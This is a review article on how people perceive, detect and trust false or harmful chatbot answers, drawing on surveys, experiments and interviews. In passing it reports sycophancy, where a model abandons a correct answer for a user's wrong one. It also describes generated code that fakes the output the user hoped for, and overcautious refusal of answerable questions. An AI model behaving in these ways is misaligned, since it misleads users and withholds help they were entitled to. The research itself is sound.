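# How people judge false and harmful answers from generative AI

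## False answers, harmful answers and the people who judge them

Researchers in computing, communication and psychology study how people judge false and harmful answers from generative AI, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. These chatbots use large language models, programs that learn statistical patterns from a very large body of text and write by predicting one word after another. Right and wrong answers are produced the same way and read much alike, so readers often have to work out which is which. Researchers want to know how well readers do this, what they then do with the answer, and whether a warning or a list of sources helps.

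A hallucination is a plausible statement from a generative model that is false or has no support in any source. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* limits the term to false statements. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. On three attempts it gave three different dates, in January, June and July, all of them wrong because Kalai was born in autumn.

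A harmful answer is one that insults, stereotypes, encourages violence or self-harm, or gives advice that would hurt someone who followed it. If a student tells a chatbot that he has failed an exam for the third time, and it replies that he is an embarrassment and should stop wasting his teachers' time, the reply is harmful even though it contains no factual error. Accurate advice can also do harm, such as a starvation diet with correct calorie counts given to a reader with an eating disorder.

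False answers that do little harm are just as easy to find. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, asked three chatbots what the letters PGGB stand for, and all three confidently made up an answer, one of which was "Perfect Guard Group Buy". They note that a made-up acronym is less harmful than a made-up elevator capacity limit, which is both false and dangerous. A check against sources would catch the acronym but miss the insult, while a filter for abusive language would do the opposite.

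### Supply and demand

Shao (2025), in *New sources of inaccuracy?*, adapts the distinction between supply and demand from communication research to false content of this kind. Supply is how the false message comes about, and demand is how people interpret and react to it. In Shao's opening example, from February 2025, Google's AI Overview, the summary shown with search results, presented an April Fools' joke about microscopic bees powering computers as fact. On the supply side, the joke had got into the system's material and no filter stopped it, while on the demand side, a person saw a confidently worded summary with a source attached.

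Nobody at Google meant to mislead anyone. In Shao's view, this lack of intent distinguishes hallucinations from most human misinformation, which researchers usually trace to bias, motive or deceit. Fact-checking and similar remedies assume a human source with something to gain or a belief to defend, but a hallucination has no such source for readers to suspect. Shao suggests that fluency and an authoritative tone may make hallucinations persuasive, but calls the idea speculative and says it needs testing.

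Shao also concedes that supply and demand overlap, because a vague question can help produce a false answer. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) put 142 factual questions to five open-weight models (models that anyone may download), once in full and once without the key detail. A question about Geronimo's tribe, for example, became "Of which tribe was this chief?" The models asked for the missing detail or declined to answer on 33.7% of the stripped questions. Of the answers they gave, 39.1% were wrong for full questions and 52.0% for stripped ones. Few people type questions this bare, but many leave out something the system needs.

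### Why language models still produce fluent falsehoods

Errors in the training text are an obvious cause, though Kalai and colleagues show that a model would produce falsehoods even without them. Their argument turns on a simpler task: sorting statements into valid and invalid ones, from a pile that holds equal numbers of each. Any language model can do this sorting if one counts a statement as valid whenever the model gives it a probability above a set threshold. They prove that, apart from small correction terms,

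share of false output ≥ 2 × share of sorting mistakes.

Spelling follows patterns, so models rarely make mistakes when sorting correct spellings from incorrect ones, and they rarely misspell words. An obscure person's birthday follows no pattern. If the date never appeared in the training text, sorting true birthdays from false ones is little better than a coin toss, which is wrong half the time. Because the rate of wrong answers is roughly at least twice the rate of sorting mistakes, nearly all the model's answers about such birthdays would be wrong. For arbitrary facts like these, Kalai and colleagues derive a rule of thumb that the hallucination rate should be at least the share of facts that occur exactly once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays occur once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Capitals of countries occur many times, and models seldom get them wrong.

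The result applies to models that have completed only the first stage of training. Later stages reduce hallucination, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the way the field scores its models keeps it from falling further. Most popular tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a one-in-ten chance of being right therefore earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" earns zero. With a penalty of one point per error, the same guess would average minus 0.8.

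Accuracy scores can favor a model that makes more errors. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini had slightly higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, although o4-mini got more than three quarters of the questions wrong and GPT-5-mini, which often declined to answer, made far fewer errors. Kalai and colleagues also tested a simple remedy on four leading models. They asked each question twice and withheld the answer if the two attempts disagreed. For Gemini 3 Pro, wrong answers fell from about 28% to about 9% of all questions, but accuracy also fell, from 71% to 61%, so a developer who looks only at accuracy would reject the remedy. They propose stating the scoring in each test question. When the scoring was stated, the remedy improved scores for all four models, even when errors carried no penalty. They acknowledge that ordinary users seldom say how serious a mistake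 would be for them.

Developers commonly train models on human ratings of answers. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), raters often prefer a confident, fluent answer to a hedged one, so training rewards sounding confident as well as being correct. If so, human judgement shapes an answer before any user reads it. Kalai and colleagues point out that the same kind of training has also reduced some falsehoods, such as conspiracy theories and common misconceptions.

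Shao calls hallucinations "structurally inevitable", whereas Kalai and colleagues attribute them to incentives that developers could change. The disagreement is narrower than it sounds, because both accept that a model will lack some facts. A model can avoid stating a falsehood by declining to answer when it lacks the fact, and some current models decline very often.

The best models still get some factual questions wrong. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), a test of factual recall in six fields including health and law, Claude Fable 5.2 at its highest setting answered 79% of questions correctly. Its net score, the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, was 67, so it got about 12% wrong. The testers had removed questions that had become too easy, so the error rate in everyday use is probably lower.

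The same test has a separate measure called the hallucination rate, which is the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not correct, including partial and withheld ones. Gemini 4 Carbon had the lowest rate, 4%, which means that when it failed to give the right answer, it nearly always withheld one. By the same formula, Claude Fable 5.2's rate would be somewhat over half. Neither figure is the probability that a particular answer is false.

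The wording of an answer doesn't help readers much in judging whether it is right, either. In the experiment by Sadi and colleagues, 75.3% of wrong answers carried no hedge such as "I think" or "might". Hedged answers were wrong more often than unhedged ones (64.0% against 40.2%), but a reader who trusted the unhedged answers would still have been misled about two times in five. The experiment used open-weight models with their reasoning turned down or off, and some of the questions were designed to trick or referred to missing answer options, so its error rates are a poor guide to those of the leading chatbots.

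### What it means to judge an answer

The perceived accuracy of an answer is how accurate a person believes it to be. For example, a woman asks a chatbot how many tablets of a painkiller she may take in a day. The chatbot answers six, but the leaflet in the packet gives a maximum of four. A researcher asks her how accurate the answer seems on a scale from 1 to 5, and she gives it a 4. The answer's perceived accuracy is therefore 4, even though the answer is wrong.

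A single rating cannot show whether she is any good at telling right answers from wrong ones, since she may give everything a 4. The researcher needs her ratings of several answers, some correct and some false. If the correct ones average 4.2 and the false ones 3.5, her discernment is the difference, 0.7. If both average 4, it is zero. (Some experiments use signal detection measures instead, which separate this ability from a general readiness to believe.)

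Trust is her willingness to depend on the chatbot, and researchers usually measure it by asking her. Reliance is what she does with the answer, whether she takes six tablets, checks the leaflet first, or ignores the chatbot. Trust and reliance can differ. She may call the chatbot trustworthy and still read the leaflet, because a mistake with medicine would be worse than spending half a minute reading. Or she may distrust the chatbot, find that she has thrown the leaflet away, and take the six tablets anyway. A researcher with only a trust questionnaire would wrongly think her in danger in the first case and safe in the second.

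In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked participants about satisfaction and perceived accuracy separately, to see whether people might prefer an answer they doubted to no answer at all.

John Lee and Katrina See, writing about automation well before chatbots, proposed that trust should match what a system can do. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe, 2025) applies Lee and See's model to language models. Trust is calibrated when it matches how dependable the system is for the task at hand. Overtrust leads people to accept hallucinations, while undertrust leads them to forgo sound help. The woman in the example might reasonably trust a chatbot to shorten her emails but not to answer questions about doses.

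Ryser and colleagues describe overtrust as excessive reliance, which treats trust and reliance as the same thing, although the painkiller case shows that they can differ. Their model is still useful because it gives a standard for judging either one and shows what a user would need to know. Prior experience, knowledge of the subject and the stakes of the decision all affect how much people trust an answer, and each experience influences the next judgement. But people learn nothing from an error they don't notice, or they learn the wrong lesson because they count the false answer as another success.

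### What a user may meet besides the answer

A safeguard is any measure meant to reduce the risk from false or harmful answers. The simplest is a warning, such as a note under the chat box that AI can make mistakes. Shao says the effect of these small disclaimers on public trust is unknown. A factuality indicator is a cue shown with a particular answer to help people judge it, such as a confidence label or a list of sources. In the painkiller case, a label might mark the dose as uncertain, and a list of sources might link to the official leaflet. With both warnings and indicators, users still see the answer and have to check it themselves.

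Other safeguards change what the user gets. A system may refuse to answer because it lacks the information or classifies the request as unsafe. Refusals prevent some errors but also withhold some useful answers. Nahar and colleagues cite a test in which one version of the model Llama 3.1 had the lowest hallucination rate on the questions it answered, but wrongly refused 56.77% of the questions that had an answer. In a rewrite, a second model removes the harmful content from a reply before the user sees it, producing a mitigated answer. The insulted student would get a reply about his exam without the insult.

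### How researchers study these judgements

Researchers can use surveys to estimate how common an experience is, but respondents can report only the errors they noticed. One participant in the study by Ryser and colleagues wrote, "I haven't noticed them, but I can't rule out being affected". Interviews and open-ended written answers are better for learning people's reasons, such as why someone checked one answer but not another. Ryser and colleagues collected written accounts from 192 people because most earlier studies had set participants fixed tasks and so revealed little about everyday use. In both surveys and interviews, people's answers are affected by what they remember and how they want to appear. Records of use, such as app reviews, conversation ratings and court filings, show what people did outside a study. However, these records overrepresent people who had a reason to complain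 and leave out most of those who never noticed anything wrong.

In an experiment, the researcher knows which answers are false and can change one thing at a time. Nahar and colleagues took 599 participants through 18 exchanges each and prepared correct and false answers to the same questions, so that a difference in ratings could not come from the topic. The experiment was less realistic than ordinary use because participants had not chosen the questions and the answers had no consequences for them. If a warning lowers people's ratings in an experiment, they may have read the answer more carefully or simply become suspicious of everything. Ratings of correct answers and participants' own explanations help researchers tell which happened. For this reason, some researchers run mixed-methods studies, which combine numerical data with interviews or written comments and use each to interpret the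 other. They often use thematic analysis, in which they label passages in the comments and group the labels into recurring themes that they can compare with the ratings.

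## Surveys of how often people meet false answers and whether they check them

Large public surveys have asked about AI errors since late 2024. The widest, *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), questioned 48,340 adults online in 47 countries between November 2024 and mid-January 2025. The accounting and consulting firm KPMG funded the team, which worked at the University of Melbourne. Each country's sample had at least 1,001 people, and most samples matched official statistics on age, gender and region.

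### How many people say they have met a false answer

In the same University of Melbourne and KPMG report, 54% of people said they had personally experienced or observed inaccurate outcomes from AI. The questions covered AI in general and three specific uses (generative AI, AI in healthcare and AI in human resources), and a person who had only watched a colleague get a wrong answer could say yes. The figure is therefore not the share of chatbot users who have received a false answer.

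For *Relatively few Americans are getting news from AI chatbots like ChatGPT*, the US polling organization Pew Research Center surveyed 5,153 US adults from August 18 to 24, 2025. Nine percent got news from chatbots often or sometimes, and another 16% did so rarely. About half of these users said they at least sometimes came across news there that they thought was inaccurate, including 16% who said this happened often or extremely often. Another 22% said rarely or never, and 29% were not sure. A third of these users said it was difficult to determine what was true, 24% said it was easy and 42% were not sure.

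In the same survey, SSRS reports, 90% of US adults said they at least sometimes came across inaccurate news of any kind, and 42% said they did so often or extremely often. Chatbots seem to do well by comparison, but these figures cover every source a person uses, and most of the chatbot group got news from chatbots only rarely, so they had few chances to meet an error. The answer options may matter too. When Pew Research Center (2025) asked about telling what is true in news in general, it offered only "difficult" and "easy" as answers, and telephone interviewers did not read out "don't know". For chatbots, "not sure" was the most common response. If the same people had been forced to choose between "difficult" and "easy", both shares would have been higher.

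### Errors that people miss

Since people can report only the errors they notice, a low count may mean that the answers were accurate or that people missed the errors. Suppose two people each ask a chatbot 50 questions a month. One receives five false answers and notices one of them, while the other receives a single false answer and notices it. Both tell a pollster that they met one error, although the first person believed four false answers. False alarms raise the count, because "news they think is inaccurate" includes correct reports that people refuse to believe.

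The age differences in the August 2025 survey are hard to interpret for the same reason. Pew Research Center found that 59% of people under 30 who got news from chatbots at least sometimes saw news they thought was inaccurate, compared with 51% of those aged 30 to 49, 43% of those aged 50 to 64 and 36% of those 65 and older. Younger people may ask for news more often, catch more of the errors, or be quicker to call something false. If younger people catch more of the errors, the older users who report the fewest are most at risk of being misled.

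In 2025 the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters, examined 3,000 answers to news questions from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Pew Research Center reports that 81% of the answers had some problem and 45% had at least one significant issue. If errors occurred independently at that rate, a person who asked five questions would have a 95% chance of getting at least one answer with a significant issue. Yet about half of the people who got news from chatbots that year said they rarely or never saw inaccurate news there, or were not sure.

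The two results measure slightly different things. A significant issue need not be a false statement, and users may ask easier questions than the testers did. Still, the difference is large enough to suggest that many users missed errors. Both results concern 2025 systems, and newer ones may make fewer errors.

### Trust by topic, age and experience

Few people who get health information from chatbots think it is highly accurate. Pew Research Center surveyed 5,111 US adults from October 20 to 26, 2025, for *Where Do Americans Get Health Information, and What Do They Trust?* Of those who used chatbots for health information, 18% rated it highly accurate and 23% rated it not too or not at all accurate. Among people who got information from doctors and other providers, 65% rated it highly accurate, as did 48% of those who used major health websites and 7% of those who used social media. But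 48% of the chatbot users found the information highly convenient to get.

Trust looks higher for search and news. Pew Research Center's *Americans have mixed feelings about AI summaries in search results*, which draws on the August 2025 survey, reports that 53% of people who had seen such summaries had at least some trust in them. Reuters Institute (2026) used a YouGov survey of almost 100,000 people in 48 markets for its *Digital News Report 2026*. Weekly use of chatbots for news rose from 7% to 10% globally, according to the University of Oxford, but not in the UK or the US, according to Press Gazette. The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low* reports that 44% of active users trust AI-generated news.

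These percentages can't be used to rank the topics, because "highly accurate" is a higher standard than "at least some trust". Only 6% of people who had seen search summaries trusted them a lot, and by that standard search would seem to be the least trusted of the three.

Younger people seem to like AI answers more than older people do, but not to trust them more. In the October 2025 survey, similar shares of older and younger users said that health information from chatbots was accurate. Adults under 50 were more likely than older adults to find it highly personalized (30% vs. 10%) and easy to understand (47% vs. 31%). Younger people also found search summaries more useful.

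Experience makes a bigger difference. Of people who got health information from chatbots often or extremely often, 45% rated it highly accurate, compared with 13% of those who did so sometimes or rarely. Good experiences may have built this trust, but people who already trusted chatbots may also have used them more, and some frequent users may have accepted errors without noticing them. Surveys of users also leave out many people who doubt chatbots. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Americans and AI 2026*, surveyed 5,119 US adults from February 17 to 23, 2026, and found that about half never used chatbots, and that most of these non-users gave possible inaccuracy as a reason.

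Trust can also fall while use grows. The University of Melbourne and KPMG researchers had already surveyed 17 of the countries in their study in 2022, just before ChatGPT was released. Between then and the end of 2024, the share of people in those countries willing to rely on AI systems fell from 52% to 43%, while the share of employees who used AI at work rose from 54% to 67%. The researchers suggest that people met hallucinations and adjusted their expectations, which would make their trust better calibrated. This is plausible, but they did not test it, and worry about AI in general rose over the same period.

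People respond much more positively when asked whether chatbots are helpful than when asked whether they are accurate. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports a survey of 3,488 US adults from June 22 to 28, 2026. Of those who used chatbots for health, 47% found the information extremely or very helpful, 48% somewhat helpful and only 5% not too or not at all helpful. The survey did not show that people's views of chatbots' accuracy had improved since October. Someone may find a quick, clear explanation of their lab results very helpful without knowing whether it is right.

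Even the measured number of users depends on how the question is worded. In October 2025, 22% of US adults said they got health information from chatbots at least sometimes. In a February 2026 poll by the health research organization KFF, which PBS cites, about 3 in 10 said they had sought it from AI tools in the past year. In June 2026, 34% said they ever used chatbots for at least one of eight listed reasons, such as understanding lab results or deciding whether to see a doctor. Use may well have grown between October and June, but "ever" also includes more people than "at least sometimes", and a list of reasons reminds people of occasions they had forgotten.

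### How many people check

The most quoted figure on checking, 66%, comes from the employees in the Melbourne survey, who made up about two thirds of the sample. Gillespie and colleagues asked those who used AI at work how often they had "relied on AI output without evaluating the information". Of these employees, 34% answered "never", 24% "rarely", and 42% "sometimes", "often" or "very often". The report's 66% combines all the answers other than "never", so it includes employees who did this only once as well as those who do it every day.

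The New Times, a newspaper in Rwanda, described the 66% as people who rely on AI output "without evaluating accuracy", but the survey item doesn't mention accuracy. Someone may evaluate whether an answer is relevant or well written without considering whether it is true.

A separate item did mention accuracy, asking employees how often they "verify the accuracy of AI output before using it". A little over half chose "most of the time" or "always", and fewer than one in ten chose "never". An employee who usually checks but has sometimes skipped it belongs to both this majority and the 66%. Depending on the question and the cut-off, the share of employees who fail to check could be reported from this one survey as 66%, 42% or less than 10%.

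The survey was anonymous, but Gillespie and colleagues warn that employees may still have underreported careless use, and they may likewise have overstated how often they check answers. Fifty-six percent admitted they had made mistakes in their work because of AI. The researchers think hallucinated content probably caused many of these mistakes, though misreading a correct answer could also cause them.

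The figures are much lower when surveys ask about opening sources. The Decoder, citing the *Digital News Report 2026*, reports that only 4% of active users of AI news regularly click through to the original sources. Morning Consult (2025) asked 2,208 US adults on May 16 to 18, 2025, what they typically did when they looked something up with a search engine. Ten percent said they always referred only to the AI summary, and 18% said they usually referred to it but sometimes scrolled further down. Clicking and scrolling are not the same as checking, since a person may open a source out of interest in the story or check a claim by asking a friend.

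Browsing records support the low figures for clicking on sources. Pew Research Center analyzed the browsing of 900 US adults who had agreed to share it. In March 2025, 58% of them made at least one Google search that produced an AI summary. They very rarely clicked on the sources cited in the summary, according to Library Learning Space.

People check more when checking is easy. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes an experiment by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar in which 477 people asked a chatbot a health question and got false information. Nearly half of the participants checked the answer when the researchers offered a button for doing so. The participants knew they were testing a new health assistant, which may have made them more careful than they would be at home.

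### What 63 chatbot users can establish

Yun and Bickmore (2025) asked directly about both checking and acting on advice. They surveyed 297 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, about how they looked for health information online. Almost all of them (98%) used search engines, and 63 used chatbots. Of those 63, 12 cross-checked the information and 30 followed the advice. (The published percentages, 19.4% and 48.4%, fit 62 people better than 63, perhaps because one person skipped the questions.)

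Between 18 and 30 people followed advice they had not checked, depending on how many of the 12 who cross-checked were among the 30 who followed the advice. These counts also don't show whether the advice was right, and an unchecked answer does no harm if it is correct.

With only 63 people, these estimates are imprecise. Even if the 63 were a random sample of everyone who uses chatbots for health, the 12 who cross-checked would be compatible with a true rate of about 11% to 30%. For following the advice, the range would be about 36% to 60%. By comparison, Pew Research Center (2026) asked 1,306 users its June 2026 question about helpfulness, which gives a margin of error of about 3 percentage points either way, or somewhat more after weighting.

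Comparisons among the 63 users are even less reliable. If 8 of 32 younger users and 4 of 31 older users had cross-checked, the rate among younger users would be nearly twice as high. But a gap at least that large would occur by chance about one time in five if age made no difference. A larger sample from the same website would narrow these ranges, but it would still be made up of people who do paid tasks online, who may be more comfortable with new software than the average patient.

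Yun and Bickmore also found that people cross-checked and followed chatbot information less often than information from search engines, health websites, forums or social media. They see the lower rate of following as a sign of caution. The lower rate of checking is harder to explain as caution, unless people saw no need to check advice they did not intend to follow, or asked chatbots only minor questions. Participants rated the quality and trustworthiness of all the sources similarly. The firmest result is that most of the 63 did not cross-check, and this would hold for similar users even if their rate of cross-checking were at the top of the 11% to 30% range.

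### Hallucinations and dependence

A survey taken at one moment can't show whether false answers change how people use AI. In *GAI hallucinations and user dependence*, Liu, Jiang and Pang (2026) placed their questionnaire inside an experiment. In October 2025 they recruited 546 people, mostly Chinese users, of whom 71% were students. Everyone read the same chatbot exchange about the approval of a Chinese quantum-encryption standard, a subject the researchers chose because few people know about it. Half saw a note that experts had verified the answer as accurate, and the other half saw a note that it contained false or fabricated information.

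The participants then rated statements from 1 to 7. Trust averaged 5.50 in the group with the "accurate" note and 4.43 in the group with the "fabricated" note. Dependence averaged 3.25 and 2.94, respectively. The researchers defined dependence as a problem with use, such as difficulty cutting down, discomfort without access, or interference with work or study. Someone who uses a chatbot all day without any of these problems would score low.

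This design supports the causal claim that telling people an answer is fabricated, rather than verified by experts, lowers their trust. But both groups saw a note, so the experiment can't show how much of the difference came from the warning and how much from the reassurance. The groups also differed at the outset, with students making up 63% of one and 78% of the other. This imbalance may have arisen partly because a facilitator showed the exchange to everyone in a session at once, so they all saw the same note. Adjusting for education and occupation changed the main estimates very little.

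The experiment does not show that hallucinations make people less dependent on AI, because participants spent only a minute or so reading one exchange, which is too short a time to lose a habit. More likely, people who had just heard that the chatbot made things up described their existing habits a little differently.

Liu and colleagues also examined how the notes might be linked to dependence. Participants with lower trust, a weaker sense of control or more frustration tended to have lower dependence scores. Those who felt more unease about relying on the tool, which the researchers call cognitive dissonance, also reported less dependence, but this link reversed when the researchers adjusted for the other reactions. Participants answered all these questions in one sitting, so the order of events is unknown. Unease might increase dependence, or people who already struggle to cut down might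 feel more uneasy when they learn of an error. The researchers rule out causal conclusions about these links.

Participants who read the same exchange rated its errors on a scale from 1 (none) to 7 (serious). The average rating was 2.07 among those told that the exchange was accurate and 6.26 among those told that it was fabricated. They knew little about the subject and relied on the note they had been given. False answers in ordinary use carry no such note, so people who know as little about the subject may not notice the errors, and may therefore not report them in any of these surveys.

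## Interviews and written accounts of noticing an error

People who notice a false answer can explain what gave it away, what they think caused it and what they did next. Chat logs seldom show any of this. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) notes that a transcript often doesn't show whether a user ended a conversation because they got the answer they wanted or because they gave up. Researchers therefore interview users or ask them to write about their experiences.

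Ryser and colleagues surveyed 192 people between December 2024 and January 2025 with 4 multiple-choice and 11 open questions, using ChatGPT as the example. Of the participants, 65% lived in Germany and 29% in Switzerland. Five had never used a language model and only explained why, so the results cover the other 187.

### What gives a false answer away

Of these 187 users, 68% remembered encountering a hallucination, 18% said they never had and 14% were unsure. Most of those who remembered one (58%) said they noticed it because the content was poor, for example inconsistent or wrong. Another 5%, about six people, mentioned intuition or common sense.

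Technically trained users also rely heavily on impressions. Shoufan and Esmaeil (2026), in *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective*, asked 63 final-year computer engineering students what hallucinations they had seen, how they identified them and what they thought caused them. Of the 96 usable comments on detection, 54% described an impression of the answer, such as that it was illogical, off the point, too long, too general or lacking sources. The other 46% described a check. About seven in ten of these comments mentioned consulting another source, such as lecture slides or a textbook, or running the code, and the rest mentioned questioning the same model again.

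Students most often mentioned wrong or invented sources, which made up nearly a quarter of 87 comments. The next most common error was other invented information, such as false details in a scientist's biography. Students also described code that looked correct but didn't work, and conversations in which the model kept repeating the same failed solution. Some had seen it drop its own answer for a student's wrong one, behavior that researchers call sycophancy. A further 14% of the comments concerned incomplete, vague or irrelevant replies, which are hallucinations only if they also contain something false or unsupported.

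Shoufan and Esmaeil doubt that invented sources are the most common error. A quick search shows whether a paper exists, but finding a flaw in an argument may take an expert.

*Banal Deception and Human-AI Ecosystems*, published by Zhan, Xu and colleagues in October 2025, gives a different list. They surveyed 220 ChatGPT users in the UK and the US and interviewed 12 of them in early 2024. In the survey, 54% reported oversimplified answers, 47% outdated information, 40% factual inaccuracies and 16% fabricated stories. Respondents chose from the researchers' categories, whereas the students used their own words. An oversimplified answer may also be true, and outdated information was a bigger problem in early versions of ChatGPT, which one interviewee remembered as having no information from after 2021.

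Interviewees found partly correct answers especially hard to judge. A marketing manager asked ChatGPT for the leading thinkers in her field and got a list that mixed real people with invented ones. Anyone who recognized the first few names would have had good reason to believe the others were real too.

People can take even longer to notice errors that match what they expect. Viana, Erickson and colleagues (2026), in *If You're Not Doing It, Somebody Else Is*, interviewed 36 graduate students at a US university. One had used ChatGPT to write code for a statistical graph. The graph looked right but stayed the same whatever data the student put in, because the code contained a function that generated the output the student had hoped to see.

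Ryser and colleagues count intuition among the factors that shape trust. They describe it as a fast, unconscious judgement that draws on familiarity, unlike deliberate reasoning from past experience. They recommend it particularly when a person can't check an answer, though they acknowledge that it can produce false confidence. Shoufan and Esmaeil are more worried, because their students knew that chatbots could be convincingly wrong and still judged mostly by impression. People may also be quicker to doubt answers that contradict their beliefs than answers that confirm them.

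The accounts can't show how good people's intuition is, because participants could recall only the errors it caught. Sensing that something is wrong is a sensible reason to check an answer one would otherwise accept. Skipping a check because an answer feels right, as the graph did, is riskier.

### How researchers turn comments into findings

Shoufan and Esmaeil's percentages come from thematic analysis. They divided the students' answers into segments that each expressed an idea, and gave each segment one or more short labels, called codes. They coded a remark that ChatGPT had cited papers that don't exist as "fabricated citations", then grouped this code with "non-existent sources" and "wrong authors" into a theme about citations. The question about types of error drew 152 comments, which they sorted into 42 codes and then four themes.

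Two people may read the same remark differently, so a second researcher usually checks the codes. Shoufan coded all the answers, and the second researcher agreed with 87% of the codes for types of error and about 93% of those for detection and causes. Agreement is fairly easy to reach this way, since people may accept a label they would not have chosen themselves. Two researchers in Zhan and colleagues' study coded most of the interviews separately before comparing results. Their agreement averaged 0.84 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

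The students' percentages are shares of comments, so a student who gives three examples may be counted three times, while one who always checks sources but doesn't think to mention it isn't counted. Similarly, more people may use intuition than the 5% who mentioned it to Ryser and colleagues.

Interviewers often stop when new interviews produce no new codes, a point they call saturation. Zhan and colleagues reached it after seven of their 12 transcripts. This suggests that they had found the main themes among people like those they interviewed, but they could easily have missed a rare view. If 5% of users hold some belief, a random sample of 12 users has a 54% chance of including nobody who holds it. Ryser and colleagues say they reached saturation because they had so many responses, but saturation depends on whether the later responses added anything new.

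Saturation doesn't show how common a view is, either. Ryser and colleagues recruited through their university, LinkedIn and e-mail, and 82% of the users who responded already knew about hallucinations. They suggest that the size and variety of their sample make the results representative of people with similar cultural backgrounds, but a larger sample doesn't correct for who chooses to respond. If half of all users have noticed a hallucination, and these users are twice as likely as others to answer a questionnaire about chatbots, about two thirds of the respondents will report a hallucination, whether 200 people answer or 20,000.

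Zhan and colleagues surveyed only people who said they had received deceptive answers. The results can help explain how such people react, but they can't be used to estimate how many ChatGPT users have received such answers.

### Trust after an error

Of the 187 users Ryser and colleagues surveyed, 49% said hallucinations had not changed their trust, 20% reported a slight loss and 31% a large one. These figures cover all respondents, so some of the 49% may never have noticed a hallucination. Others had expected errors from the start. The 49% ranged from people who hardly trusted ChatGPT to a few who trusted it almost completely before and after.

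Some people lost trust during the survey because it showed them an example of a hallucination. One participant wrote that it had made them unsure of every answer they had ever received from AI. Another had used ChatGPT to summarize many texts and wondered whether to give it up. Ryser and colleagues mention only these two cases, but there may have been more, since 18% of the users had not been familiar with hallucinations. The 31% therefore combines the effects of encountering errors in everyday use and of learning from the researchers that such errors exist.

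Four of the 12 people Zhan and colleagues interviewed trusted ChatGPT less after encountering inaccuracies. A few others started with little trust in it but gained some as they found it useful.

Many people also vary their trust with the stakes. One participant in the survey by Ryser and colleagues trusted ChatGPT's information "100%" when a mistake would be acceptable, but only 70–80% when the information had to be correct. These numbers make more sense as measures of willingness to rely on an answer than as estimates of its accuracy, because an answer does not become less likely to be true when more depends on it. A 10% chance of error may be acceptable when choosing a film but not when submitting an essay.

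Of the users, 11% said they consciously adjusted their trust to the situation, and 25% described checking more when a mistake would have worse consequences. Before checking, another participant considered how much harm a wrong answer could do, how well they could judge the answer from their own knowledge, and how illogical it seemed. Most of Zhan and colleagues' interviewees also said they decided whether to check based on the importance of the task.

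Ryser and colleagues conclude that people recalibrated their trust after hallucinations instead of losing it altogether. Their survey shows that trust varied with the task, but trust is calibrated only if it also matches how dependable the system is, which the survey did not measure. Someone who trusts a chatbot less for essays than for shopping may still trust it too much for both.

Liu and Lin interviewed 29 AI engineers and users and found that the engineers regarded hallucinations as normal at an early stage of the technology, while the users' tolerance depended on the context. This may be because engineers can judge a system by how often it fails across many answers, while a user has to deal with the one false answer in front of them. Liu and Lin also used a broader definition of hallucination that included answers that did not fit what the user intended, so an accurate but off-topic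 reply could count as one.

### What people think went wrong

Even some of the computer engineering students pictured a language model as a search engine that looked up answers in a store of data. One thought that models "check their dataset for the closest piece of data". On this view, a model makes something up when the search fails, and complete data would solve the problem.

More students blamed the way models generate text. They said that a model predicts likely words, always has to produce an answer, or cannot check whether the answer is true. Others gave a related explanation, that the model doesn't understand its own output. A smaller group blamed vague or incomplete prompts.

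Shoufan and Esmaeil treat the search-engine view as a misconception, but students who held it were right that gaps in the training text matter. Kalai and colleagues showed that models are especially likely to get a fact wrong if it rarely appears in that text. The mistake is to think that the model looks facts up and detects when one is missing. The comparison with a search engine works better for a chatbot that searches the web, although such a chatbot can still misreport what it finds.

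Few people seem to think of a chatbot as a liar. Zhan and colleagues use the media scholar Simone Natale's term "banal deception" for cases in which people come to believe something false without the system intending to mislead them. Fluent, conversational answers can encourage this by making people less likely to stop and think. Nine of the 12 interviewees said that ChatGPT could not deceive intentionally because it had no consciousness. One, a robotics engineer, said, "It hasn't lied to me. I take it as incompetence." Half of the interviewees could not suggest a cause for the false answers.

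In the survey, 50% of respondents held ChatGPT's designers or creators responsible for misleading answers, 21% blamed ChatGPT itself and 10% blamed users. The interviewee who held ChatGPT solely responsible said that he dealt directly with it and didn't consider who else might be involved, so blaming ChatGPT doesn't necessarily mean believing that it lied.

People with little experience of language models may be more inclined to see intentions in them. Rapp, Di Lodovico and Di Caro (2025), in *How do people react to ChatGPT's unpredictable behavior?*, interviewed 20 people after they had received nonsensical replies from ChatGPT 3.5. Participants who had studied computer science or often used language models saw the replies as errors, while novices thought the model was acting on its own. It had seemed to them a polite helper, but now seemed an "alien" or a humanlike being that might be hostile.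 A plausible false answer may produce a weaker reaction than these nonsensical replies did, or none.

*Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) found that the way others present a chatbot can also affect these ideas. Each idea implies a different way to check an answer.

| What the chatbot resembles | Why the answer was false | What to do about it | Where this can fail |
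|---|---|---|---|
| A search engine | It found nothing, or found something wrong | Ask for the source | The source may be invented or may not support the answer |
| A text predictor | It chose likely words without checking the facts | Check important claims elsewhere | This takes time, and sometimes expertise |
| A tool that needs exact instructions | The question was unclear | Rephrase the question | Clear questions can also get false answers |
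| A person | It was ignorant, careless or dishonest | Challenge it or ask how sure it is | It may give in to a wrong objection or sound sure of a false answer |

These links between how people explain hallucinations and how they check answers are plausible but untested. Neither Shoufan and Esmaeil nor Zhan and colleagues matched the two for each person.

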